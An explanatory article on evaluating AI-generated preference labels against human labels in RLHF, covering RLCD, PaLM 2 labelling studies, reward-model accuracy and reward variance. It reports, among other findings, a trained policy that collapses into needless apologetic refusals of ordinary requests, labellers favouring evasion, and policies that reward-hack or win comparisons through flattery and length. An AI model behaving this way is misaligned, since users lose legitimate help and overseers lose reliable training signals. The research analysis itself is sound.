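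The crowdworkers who produced Bai and colleagues' older labels often rewarded evasive answers. The researchers say that asking workers to pick the more *harmful* response at each step may have contributed. When they compared finished policies under instructions that penalised evasion, the gap in harmlessness between an assistant trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller than in their earlier paper. They credit the new instructions, although they had also switched labelling companies.

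RLCD and the study by Lee and colleagues both measured agreement against the older labels, so preferring an explained refusal to an evasive one could lower a labeller's agreement score in either study.

### RLCD and agreement below chance

Yang and colleagues thought that small models were bad at judging similar responses. Their method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, avoids this judgment by making the responses differ from the start. They asked the same untrained LLaMA model for two responses to each prompt, inserting a short description such as "inoffensive response" just before one and its opposite, "offensive response", just before the other. They kept the two descriptions as similar as possible so that the responses would differ in harmlessness and little else.

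They wrote 16 such pairs of descriptions to match the principles in *Constitutional AI* and chose one pair at random each time. To increase the contrast, they attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns. The response written under the good description became the preferred one without any person or model reading it.

This can produce wrong labels. In one published example, a user asked how to vandalise someone's mailbox. The response written under the good description began by offering plenty of help, while the one written under the bad description condemned the request.

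For comparison, the researchers built a standard RLAIF dataset. LLaMA wrote two responses to the unmodified prompt and then labelled them under the *Constitutional AI* principles, without worked examples. They did all this with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and again with a 30-billion one, but the policy they trained was always the 7B model. They then checked how often each reward model preferred the same response as people did, using 2,000 human-labelled examples from Anthropic's data:

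| Labels used to train the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels, 7B | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| AI labels, 30B | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| RLCD, 7B | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| RLCD, 30B | 55.9% | 66.7% |

These figures describe reward models trained on the labels, so they reflect the effects of training as well as the quality of the labels. But random label errors would move a reward model's agreement with people towards 50%, not below it. The 7B reward model agreed with people only 35.6% of the time, so it must have learned to favour something that they consistently marked down. Reversing all its choices would have given 64.4% agreement. Both labellers produced above-chance results for helpfulness, so they could evidently handle the comparison format.

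A developer who gets such a result should first check that the labels favour the less harmful response. For example, the prompt that Lee and colleagues used for harmlessness labelling asks for the *most harmful* response, so its answers have to be reversed before training. A mistake of this kind probably doesn't explain RLCD's figures, because adding worked examples later raised the 30B result above chance.

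Low agreement didn't always lead to a bad policy. Yang and colleagues found the policy trained on the 7B model's labels fairly ineffective, but judged that the one trained on the 30B model's labels avoided harm reasonably well. Human evaluators compared 200 of the 30B policy's responses with those of the matching RLCD policy, on a scale where the two scores add up to nine. The 30B policy scored 4.29 for harmlessness to RLCD's 4.71, while the 7B policy scored 3.38 to RLCD's 5.62.

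RLCD's 7B reward model agreed with people only 52.4% of the time, yet GPT-4 judged the resulting policy more harmless than untrained LLaMA in 82.8% of comparisons. The test pairs may have been harder to judge than the outputs the reward model scored during policy training. They contained responses from Anthropic's models, which may have differed only subtly, whereas untrained LLaMA often writes openly harmful text that even a crude reward model can penalise.

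### Which side was wrong?

Yang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low agreement. A small model asked which response is "less harmful" may choose the worse one because the question contains the word "harmful". The principles also reward helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness when the user wants something dangerous. Or the human labels may be wrong, perhaps because of how the annotators' question was worded.

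Two of their experiments point to errors by the 7B labeller. In one, they kept the RLCD pairs but had LLaMA relabel them. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original RLCD labels in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons at 7B, but only 54.6% at 30B. Both policies learned from the same responses, so the gap at 7B must come mainly from the labels. In the other, they replaced the principles with four questions purely about harm, and the policy trained on the 7B labels still lost to RLCD about 80% of the time. Mixed instructions therefore can't fully explain the errors at that size. The new questions still contained words such as "harmful" and "toxic", which may have continued to cause labelling errors in the small model.

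The 30B labeller is harder to assess. The researchers repeated the labelling with the worked examples from *Constitutional AI* in the prompt, and compared each new policy with the RLCD policy built from a model of the same size. GPT-4 judged the responses:

| AI labels | Reward model's agreement with people | Win rate against RLCD, harmlessness | Win rate against RLCD, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
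| 7B, no examples | 35.6% | 15.2% | 29.0% |
| 7B, with examples | 40.6% | 19.8% | 37.1% |
| 30B, no examples | 45.7% | 39.7% | 44.7% |
| 30B, with examples | 57.0% | 57.9% | 43.1% |

At each size, the labels with higher agreement led to a more harmless policy. But the policy trained on the labels with the highest agreement was also nearly useless. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologised and said it wasn't sure how to help. It gave almost the same reply to a request for insults and to a question about breaking into a shed. The policy trained on the 30B labels without examples didn't collapse this way.

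Yang and colleagues suspect that the examples, which dealt only with harmlessness, outweighed the principles' mild encouragement to be helpful. That would also explain the rise in agreement, because the crowdworkers had been asked only about harm and had often rewarded evasion. A labeller that ignored helpfulness would match them more often and train the policy to be evasive too. If so, part of the 30B labeller's low agreement came from following a different rule, and some of its labels were better than the human labels they contradicted. Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because an agreement figure doesn't show why the labels for any particular pair differed.

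### A higher harmless rate from AI labels

Lee and colleagues got much higher agreement from PaLM 2. Across ten labelling prompts, it matched the human harmlessness labels on 69.2% to 72.1% of pairs. The best result, 72.1% or a kappa of about 0.44, came from a short prompt with two worked examples. Examples had lowered agreement for summaries and helpfulness, but here they raised it by up to 2.7 points, possibly because they showed the labeller how the annotators judged harm. In one example, a vague deflection counts as less harmful than a description of how embezzlers hide money.

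The researchers then trained one policy on the human labels and another on the AI labels for the same dataset:

| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's agreement with new human labels | 72.1% | 69.7% |
| Policy's harmless rate | 76% | 88% |
| Harmless rate, adjusted for response length | 78% | 91% |

The starting model's harmless rate was 64%. Training on AI labels instead of human labels gave a slightly worse predictor of which of two responses people would choose. But people called the responses of the policy trained with AI labels harmless more often, by 12 percentage points. That difference was statistically significant, and response length doesn't explain it.

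One likely reason is that many of the human labels carried little information about harm. Even the reward model trained on human labels matched new human labels only 72.1% of the time, less often than for summaries or helpfulness. If annotators had to choose between equally safe responses, many of their choices would have been guesses or matters of taste. An AI labeller's choices can differ from those and still be useful for training the policy to avoid harm.

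This comparison is good evidence that labels with about 70% agreement can reduce harmful responses at least as well as human labels, but much weaker evidence that the AI labels produced a better assistant. The evaluators marked responses only as harmless or harmful, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100% harmless. To rule out gains that come from refusing more, a developer also has to measure helpfulness on the same prompts and refusals on ordinary ones. Both this study and RLCD used models from 2023, so their percentages are weak evidence about current labellers.

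### Differences between groups of people

People can also disagree about safety because they hold different beliefs. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a dataset built to study this disagreement. Large and diverse pools of raters judged 1,340 conversations between people and chatbots, producing over 2.5 million ratings, or about 1,900 per conversation. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the dataset balances raters demographically and covers harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy.

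Most developers can afford only a few raters per item, so the label can depend on whom they recruit. Suppose that 40% of one group and 70% of another consider a response unsafe. If the first group makes up 80% of the annotators, 46% of all annotators will call the response unsafe, and the majority label will be "safe". If the groups are the same size, the share rises to 55% and the label becomes "unsafe". An AI labeller that answers "unsafe" would disagree with the first label but agree with the second, even though only the mix of annotators has changed.

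A developer who records which groups the annotators belong to can calculate AI–human agreement for each group. If the AI labeller matches one group much more often than another, the developer has to decide whether the standard is meant to favour that group's view. A large difference doesn't prove bias on either side. *DICES Dataset* acknowledges that researchers still have to separate sincere differences in belief from mistakes, poorly designed tasks and bad items. It also leaves open how many raters per conversation are enough to capture the differences between groups, despite the dataset's many ratings.

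### Replacing "harmful" with narrower rules

Some recent work checks responses against specific rules instead of asking broadly whether they are harmful. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) presents a code for how chatbots should behave in personal conversations, written with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. The code forbids, for example, flattering users without being asked, claiming to have a body or hobbies, and using "we" in a way that implies the chatbot is human. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, then checked whether a response broke a particular rule for each of 3,147 combinations of prompt and rule.

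Checking responses one at a time avoids choosing between two equally safe ones and makes differences between rules easier to see. If a chatbot writes "we all feel lonely sometimes", most crowdworkers asked about harm would probably judge it harmless, but the code may count it as a violation. Low agreement on such responses would mean that the crowdworkers hadn't been given the code, not that the judge had misread it.

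When Huang and colleagues replaced the judge with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, their ranking of 26 chatbots hardly changed (the rank correlation was at least 0.96). This supports using the judge to compare chatbots, but it's weak evidence that any individual label is correct. A judge that wrongly flagged an extra tenth of every chatbot's responses would produce the same ranking, and two judges that made different random mistakes could also agree on the ranking. The researchers separately checked the judge against human annotators and consider it reliable.

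Results can also vary widely between rules. Grok 4.7 had the lowest overall violation rate, 13.8%, but failed 53.1% of the checks on disclosing that it is an AI. An AI labeller's accuracy could be just as uneven, so a developer should measure it for each rule.

### Sorting disagreements against the written standard

To find out why an AI labeller and people disagree, the developer can ask people who know the written standard to adjudicate a sample. They should include pairs on which the AI and human labels agree, because both labels may be wrong in the same way. The steps are:

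1. Fix the version of the standard and decide how it treats pairs with no difference in harm.
2. Draw random samples from the disagreements and from the agreements, and mix them together.
3. Hide both labels. Two adjudicators separately mark each response as harmless or harmful, choose the better one and name the rule that decides it. They can also answer that the standard treats the two as equal or that it doesn't settle the case.
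4. Let the adjudicators discuss the pairs on which they differ. If one of them overlooked something, they correct the verdict. If both have read the rules carefully and still differ, they record a gap in the standard.
5. Compare the verdicts with the two labels, then scale the counts up to the full set.

In an invented example, an AI labeller agrees with crowdworkers on 720 of 1,000 pairs. The adjudicators read 140 of the 280 disagreements and 120 of the agreements. Each disagreement they read therefore stands for two pairs, and each agreement for six:

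| Verdict under the standard | Pairs read | Estimate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, human right | 49 | 98 |
| AI right, human wrong | 42 | 84 |
| Both right | 102 | 612 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 36 |
| Responses equal, labels differ | 21 | 42 |
| Responses equal, labels agree | 8 | 48 |
| Standard doesn't settle it, labels differ | 28 | 56 |
| Standard doesn't settle it, labels agree | 4 | 24 |

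Under the standard, 830 of the pairs have a winner. The AI labeller is right on 84 + 612 = 696 of them, or 84%, and the crowdworkers are right on 98 + 612 = 710, or 86%. Treating the human labels as correct would have put the AI's accuracy at 72% and missed the 36 pairs that both got wrong.

The estimate of shared errors is very uncertain because it is based on only six pairs. Its 95% interval is roughly 8 to 64 pairs. If the developer can adjudicate more pairs, choosing them from the agreements will reduce this uncertainty the most.

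The developer should also count separately how often the AI labeller prefers a harmful response to a safe one and how often it prefers a needless refusal to a safe, useful answer. If the sample contains only hostile prompts, a labeller that always prefers refusals will score very well. The sample should also include ordinary requests and some that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. If people are asked only which response is more harmless, they may prefer the needless refusal too, and then their agreement with the AI won't reveal the problem.

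Adjudicators often find gaps in the standard when they try to apply a rule that had seemed clear. The code in *EUDAIMONIA* lets an informed adult override its defaults, for example by asking for role-play, but an adjudicator who sees only one message may be unable to tell whether the user is an adult. In such a case, neither the AI labeller nor the annotator has made an error, and the people responsible for the standard have to decide what the label should be.

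Each language needs its own sample and adjudicators who speak it fluently. Yang and colleagues ran all their experiments in English and warn that performance could be worse in languages with fewer resources. Translating the responses into English for a single team is cheaper, but a translation can soften an insult or lose an insinuation, so the adjudicators might then judge a different response from the one the AI labelled.

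## Testing the labels by training a model on them

To find out what a policy will learn from AI labels, a developer can train one policy on them and another on human labels for the same pairs, then have people compare what the two policies write. Checking the labels against a written standard only shows how many of them are right. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a full training run the gold standard for judging a reward model, but prohibitively expensive. Researchers often use cheaper substitutes for part of the process, such as a smaller policy or an AI evaluator.

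### Designing the comparison

The policies should differ only in the labels they are trained on, so they need the same prompts, response pairs, starting model and training settings. If the settings have to differ, each policy should get the same amount of tuning. A developer who tries ten settings with the AI labels and one with the human labels will probably get a better policy from the AI labels, whatever the quality of those labels.

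The comparison should also include the starting model, to show whether preference training helped at all. Another useful control is a policy trained on labels that always mark the longer response as better. If that policy does nearly as well as the others, most of their gain may have come from length.

The people who supplied the labels should not judge the outputs. A reward model learns its annotators' habits along with their judgment of quality, so those annotators would tend to favour the policy trained on their own labels. Evaluators should see the responses in random order, without knowing which policy wrote which. The prompts should be new to both policies.

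If two policies are equally good, each should win about half the comparisons. If one policy's true win rate is 55%, the developer needs about 780 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If it is 52%, the developer needs about 4,900. A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that two sets of labels are equally good. Two training runs on identical labels can also produce policies of different quality, and testing on more prompts doesn't correct for this, so it's better to train several policies on each set.

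### Summaries and helpful answers

Lee and colleagues ran this comparison with models from 2023. Their policies and reward models all started from versions of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the family, and PaLM 2 L supplied the AI labels. Three people ranked each set of responses to the same prompt from best to worst, without ties.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, adjusted for length |
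|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The figures are win rates for the first policy in each row. Training on either set of labels clearly improved the starting model, and the evaluators had no significant preference between the two trained policies.

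Much of the improvement in summaries came with extra length. Summaries averaged 164 characters from the policy trained on AI labels and 161 from the one trained on human labels, compared with 132 from the starting model. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. The AI-trained policy's win rate against the starting model fell from 71% to 59%. The adjustment is rough because it depends on the regression describing the effect of length correctly, and it may remove some real quality, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. It hardly affects the comparison between AI and human labels because those two policies wrote summaries of similar length.

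The reward models were less evenly matched than the policies. When Lee and colleagues tested them on held-out human labels, the one trained on human labels chose the preferred summary 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. For helpfulness, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. The models trained on human labels had an advantage because their training and test labels came from the same source. They could learn the annotators' particular tastes, which would raise their accuracy without necessarily leading to responses that the new evaluators liked more. The held-out pairs also contained older responses, and a reward model's accuracy may differ on what the policy writes during training.

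The summary policies differed in their reward models' starting points as well as in their labels. The reward model for the AI labels started from a version of PaLM 2 XS already fine-tuned on summaries, and the one for the human labels started from PaLM 2 XS itself. For each set of labels, Lee and colleagues chose the starting point that produced the more accurate reward model. This is a reasonable way to tune both sides, and the effect on accuracy was small. Starting both from PaLM 2 XS would have given accuracies of 79.3% and 73.0%.

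The researchers also read the summaries. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, where the policy trained on AI labels did not. The AI-label policy wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. Evaluators then ranked 70 pairs blindly for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the scores didn't differ significantly. But 70 pairs would reveal only a large difference, so the patterns the researchers noticed might still be real.

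These results are good evidence that AI labels could replace human ones for short summaries and for the helpfulness data, at least with a small policy. They may be weaker evidence for other data. Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but after adjusting for length, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement over the starting model. So two sets of labels can tie because neither improved the policy much.

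### Whether higher agreement produced a better policy

Lee and colleagues tested whether agreement predicts the quality of the trained policy by labelling the summarization pairs with two prompts and training a policy on each set of labels. Labels from the plainest prompt matched people's labels 76.1% of the time, and those from the detailed prompt with reasoning matched 78.0% of the time. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on the labels with higher agreement 59% of the time, or 55% after adjustment for length.

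But the reward models ranked in the opposite order. The one trained on the plain prompt's labels matched 77.9% of held-out human labels, compared with 74.2% for the other. A developer choosing by reward-model accuracy would therefore have picked the worse policy.

Comparing two policies can't show whether label agreement or reward-model accuracy better predicts policy quality. With only two data points, any measure that differs between them correlates perfectly with quality, positively or negatively. Here the correlation is +1 for label agreement and −1 for reward-model accuracy. Even if agreement had no bearing on quality, the labels with higher agreement would produce the better policy about half the time.

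The labels also differed in ways other than their agreement with human labels. Bai and colleagues found that written reasoning can change a labeller's confidence, and the reward models were trained on soft labels, which record that confidence. Training also included the unclear pairs that were excluded from the agreement figures. On those pairs, the gap between the two prompts may have been larger or smaller than 1.9 points, or reversed.

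In their other experiments, a third labeller, PaLM 2 XS, labelled the same data with the detailed prompt. This model is no larger than the policy.

| Labels | Label agreement | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate against starting model | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt, main experiment | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt, prompt experiment | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |
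| PaLM 2 L, plain prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The first two rows describe the same labelling method, but their win rates differ by four percentage points. Different evaluators, different prompts or a second training run could explain this. The difference is as large as the one between the detailed and plain prompts (67% and 63%), so comparisons across experiments are rough.

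A 15-point drop in AI–human agreement had little effect on the trained policy. The policy trained on the small model's labels beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large model's labels. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.07), and both figures fell to 59% after adjusting for length.

One explanation is that the reward model averaged out some of the small model's errors. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of the clear pairs, but the reward model trained on its labels was right on 66.4% of the held-out ones. The starting model could also be improved in easy ways, such as including more of the post, and even crude labels may have been enough to teach those. Comparing the two policies directly would have been a more sensitive test, because both can beat a weak baseline for the same reasons.

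### Agreement and policy quality in simulated movement

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple found a similarly loose connection in robotics-style tasks. For *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), they trained a simulated figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged which of two movements better demonstrated each task, and the majority judgement became the human label. The synthetic labels came from the task's own hand-written reward, not a language model. The synthetic labeller preferred the movement with the higher score, so by that standard it never made a mistake.

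In the first round, both labellers judged the same pairs. The researchers trained policies on each set of labels and measured their return, the reward they earned, as a fraction of what a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward had earned:

| Task | Same label | Return with human labels | Return with synthetic labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
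| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The policies were most alike on the task where the labels agreed least. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that two sets of labels can produce similar policies without agreeing strongly. The experiment supports this, but three tasks are too few to show that lower agreement goes with more similar policies. Running was the hardest task, and the policies were tested early in training, when even the one trained on the true reward had probably learned little. Both figures could therefore be close to 1 because no policy could run yet.

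Training on human labels led to higher returns on all three tasks, even though the returns were calculated with the same reward that had produced the synthetic labels. People could call a pair a tie, but the synthetic labeller always picked a winner. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the ties helped because most of the early movements looked random. Each tie counted as a disagreement with the synthetic labeller, so some of the labels that lowered agreement may have been useful for training.

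The advantage did not last. Over ten rounds, the researchers collected new labels on movements from the improving policies. The two kinds of labels gave nearly identical results until the last round, after which the policies trained on human labels fell behind. From then on, their average return was 0.61 for standing, against 0.96 with synthetic labels, 0.80 against 0.91 for walking, and 0.53 against 0.60 for running. Yet chance-corrected agreement among the annotators had risen from about 0.1 at the start to 0.45 by the last round.

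People apparently found it harder to guide a policy that was already close to the goal. The same might happen with text, where annotators can easily reject a garbled answer but struggle to rank two good ones. A developer who measures agreement on the starting model's responses should measure it again on the trained model's.

Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether to keep only the pairs on which people agreed. They sorted the pairs by human–human agreement and trained policies on three selections:

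| Pairs used for training | Return, standing | Return, walking | Return, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training only on contested pairs gave poor results, but training only on easy pairs did worse than training on a random mixture on two tasks. All three sets were the same size, so the easy pairs probably did worse because they covered a narrower range of movements. The real differences between the sets may be larger than measured, because only 173 pairs had usable labels and the easy and contested sets therefore shared 27 pairs.

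### Reward-model accuracy and the policy

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the human-preferred response the higher score. Accuracy is also a form of AI–human agreement, measured one step later in the pipeline. Like label agreement, it is appealing because it is easy to calculate.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of the policy trained on it. They trained ten reward models on copies of a dataset in which they had randomly flipped different shares of the labels. Each model in turn served as the true human preference, and the other nine served as imperfect approximations of it. This gave 90 pairs of models to test without any human evaluation.

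For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

$$\text{share of improvement} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average score from the reward model that stands in for people. $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained with the imperfect copy, and $\pi^{*}$ is a policy trained with the stand-in itself. If their scores are 2, 4 and 5, training with the imperfect copy produced two-thirds of the improvement that training with the stand-in did.

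The rank correlation between accuracy and the result was 0.75 for best-of-n, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It was 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy therefore helped predict the result, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The correlation may be higher than developers should expect in practice, because random flips created the differences between these reward models, whereas an AI labeller's errors are often systematic.

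How well accuracy predicted the result also depended on the test pairs. For PPO, it predicted best when the preferred response was among the best available and the other was average, while for best-of-n, pairs of an average and a poor response were more informative. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO changes the policy more, so its later responses rank higher. Accuracy also became less predictive for PPO when they reworded more of the test prompts. On mathematics prompts, the correlation between accuracy and the policy's result was 0.61 for best-of-n but 0.15 for PPO. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore include many pairs of good responses in the agreement sample and take the prompts from the tasks the policy will perform.

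Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The best policies came from reward models in the middle of the accuracy range. The researchers attribute this partly to overfitting in the most accurate reward models.

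This evidence is weaker. The policies were judged by other reward models, which were right on only 70% to 78% of their own test items, barely more than the best reward models under test. The researchers varied accuracy by training reward models for different numbers of steps, so training length may explain some of the results. They also picked the best outcome from many combinations, and noise can easily make a moderately accurate reward model come out best. It's plausible that a more accurate reward model sometimes trains a worse policy, but the study doesn't show that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

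### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation of how this can happen. A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distance between them, because the policy changes faster when good responses score well above the policy's average.

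They measure that distance by the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to prompt $x$, weighted by how often the policy generates each one, so a response it never generates has no effect.

Suppose the policy writes three responses equally often, and people would rank them as best, average and poor. Reward model X ranks all three correctly but gives them almost the same score. Reward model Y ranks the best response first but puts the other two in the wrong order.

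| | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score of best response | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Score of average response | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Score of poor response | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.13 |
| Probability of best response after one step | 33.4% | 39.1% |

The last row comes from the simplest form of policy training. Each response has its own adjustable weight, and each step changes that weight by the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. With X, the policy needs about 50 steps to make as much progress as it makes in one step with Y.

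Multiplying X's scores by 40 would solve the problem here. Rescaling helps less when a reward model uses most of its range on responses the policy rarely generates. For example, it may score gibberish far below everything else but give all competent answers nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so the differences in variance were not just differences in units.

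They prove that, with everything else fixed, the time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit that grows in proportion to

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. If it is a thousand times smaller, the limit is ten times higher. This holds for any accuracy. They also prove, for a simplified policy like the one in the example, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets almost every pair wrong, as long as the second gives a very high score to one good response. That is an extreme case, constructed to show what is possible.

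In experiments closer to practice, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback prompts and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They trained other reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying how many of the pairs came from the policy. They also moved ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
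|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of those models improved the policy more than ArmoRM did, even though ArmoRM was also used to score the final results. After one pass through the prompts, the policy's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 when it was measured on UltraFeedback's. The negative values depend heavily on the squeezed reward model, which the researchers had built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. They note that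 accuracy can correlate positively with improvement in other sets of reward models.

Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the less accurate reward models, the policy stopped improving sooner and could then get worse through reward hacking. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the early improvement better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. In another experiment, with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance one produced the largest increase in its own scores but not the best policy, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another.

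Two AI labellers can therefore agree with people equally often but produce different training signals. Suppose one is confident only when a response is plainly broken and gives close to 50:50 for any two competent answers, while the other also expresses clear preferences between competent answers. If both choose the same winners, their agreement with people is identical. But a reward model trained on the first labeller's labels will probably separate the policy's usual responses less, which will make training slower. A developer can check for this by using the reward model to score several of the policy's own responses to each prompt and looking at the spread of the scores. The problem is specific to training on scores. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, where only the order of the responses matters.

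### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments also give mixed results. The 2025 paper *RewardBench 2*, which introduces a benchmark for reward models, used PPO to train policies with reward models of varying quality. It classed eight of these reward models as strong and well matched to the policy. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on later tests. The lowest-scoring of the eight produced the best policy, but a difference of about one point could easily be noise. The more secure finding is that a 13-point range in benchmark scores made almost no difference to the policies.

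*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared two benchmarks using the same 17 reward models and an 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward models' accuracy on the multilingual M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while their accuracy on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. The policies were the same in both analyses, so the difference must come from the test items. CARE may simply be closer to the tasks used to evaluate the policies, which would fit Wen and colleagues' finding about mismatched prompts.

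The labeller's reasons may also be informative. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing a response. The models' accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs, correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the policies trained with them. A score that also included the quality of the explanation correlated at 0.95. An explanation can reveal that a reward model chose the right answer for a bad reason, such as its length, which will cause errors on other pairs. However, the reward models' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a range narrow enough to weaken almost any correlation. Accuracy might still predict which of two reward models will train the better policy when the gap is larger, such as 60% versus 75%.

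*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. The paper criticizes many studies of this gap for measuring the policy indirectly, with unrelated question-answering tests or AI judges that have no criteria suited to the task. Frick and colleagues avoided this by having people on a large crowdsourcing platform judge the trained policies. They then tested which of 12 reward-model measurements, across 12 domains, best predicted those judgments.

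All these studies compare reward models, and none compares a current AI labeller with human annotators on the same pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, still cites Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI labels can match human ones on summaries and dialogue. Current labellers are much more capable than PaLM 2, but so are the policies that developers train with them. Those policies already write competent answers, so the remaining improvements are probably harder for people and models to label. The 2023 tie is therefore weak evidence of how current AI labellers would compare with human annotators.

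### What a win rate can miss

A win rate measures which response people prefer, so anything that leads them to prefer the worse response distorts it. Adjusting for length removes one such influence, but confident wording, lists and flattery can also win comparisons. If the annotators and evaluators share these tastes, a policy that exploits them will do well even when no one belongs to both groups. This happened in the *HRLAIF* experiment, where evaluators preferred the new policy while the share of its answers they judged satisfactory fell. Having evaluators also check each response for errors against sources or a known solution can expose the problem.

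A win rate also gives every prompt the same weight, so a small number of dangerous answers hardly affects it. If a policy gives one in every thousand users harmful medical advice, a test with 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing no such answer. The developer would need nearly 8,000 responses from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one harmful answer in a thousand to three. Testing rare harms separately, with prompts chosen to provoke them, takes fewer responses. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts for labelling in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

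The result also depends on the training method. In Lee and colleagues' variant without a reward model, PaLM 2 XS scored the policy's summaries directly. The resulting policy beat the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained through a reward model. After adjustment for length, the figures were 65% and 59%. Both policies used the same labelling model, but the six-point gap between them is larger than the gap between the large and small labellers in the earlier comparison. One likely reason is that a reward model becomes out of date as the policy changes, whereas the labelling model can judge each new response directly. A developer should therefore test labels with the training method that the final policy will use.

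Each training run also produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of the policy. Lee and colleagues picked four with high reward, had a language model compare their responses with the starting model's, and read a dozen examples before choosing one. The human evaluation used separate prompts, so this selection didn't inflate the reported win rates. But if the model helping to choose the checkpoint is related to the labeller, the selection may favour checkpoints that have shifted furthest towards the labeller's preferences. The developer can avoid this by fixing a selection rule before training and applying it to every policy, or by reporting results for several checkpoints.

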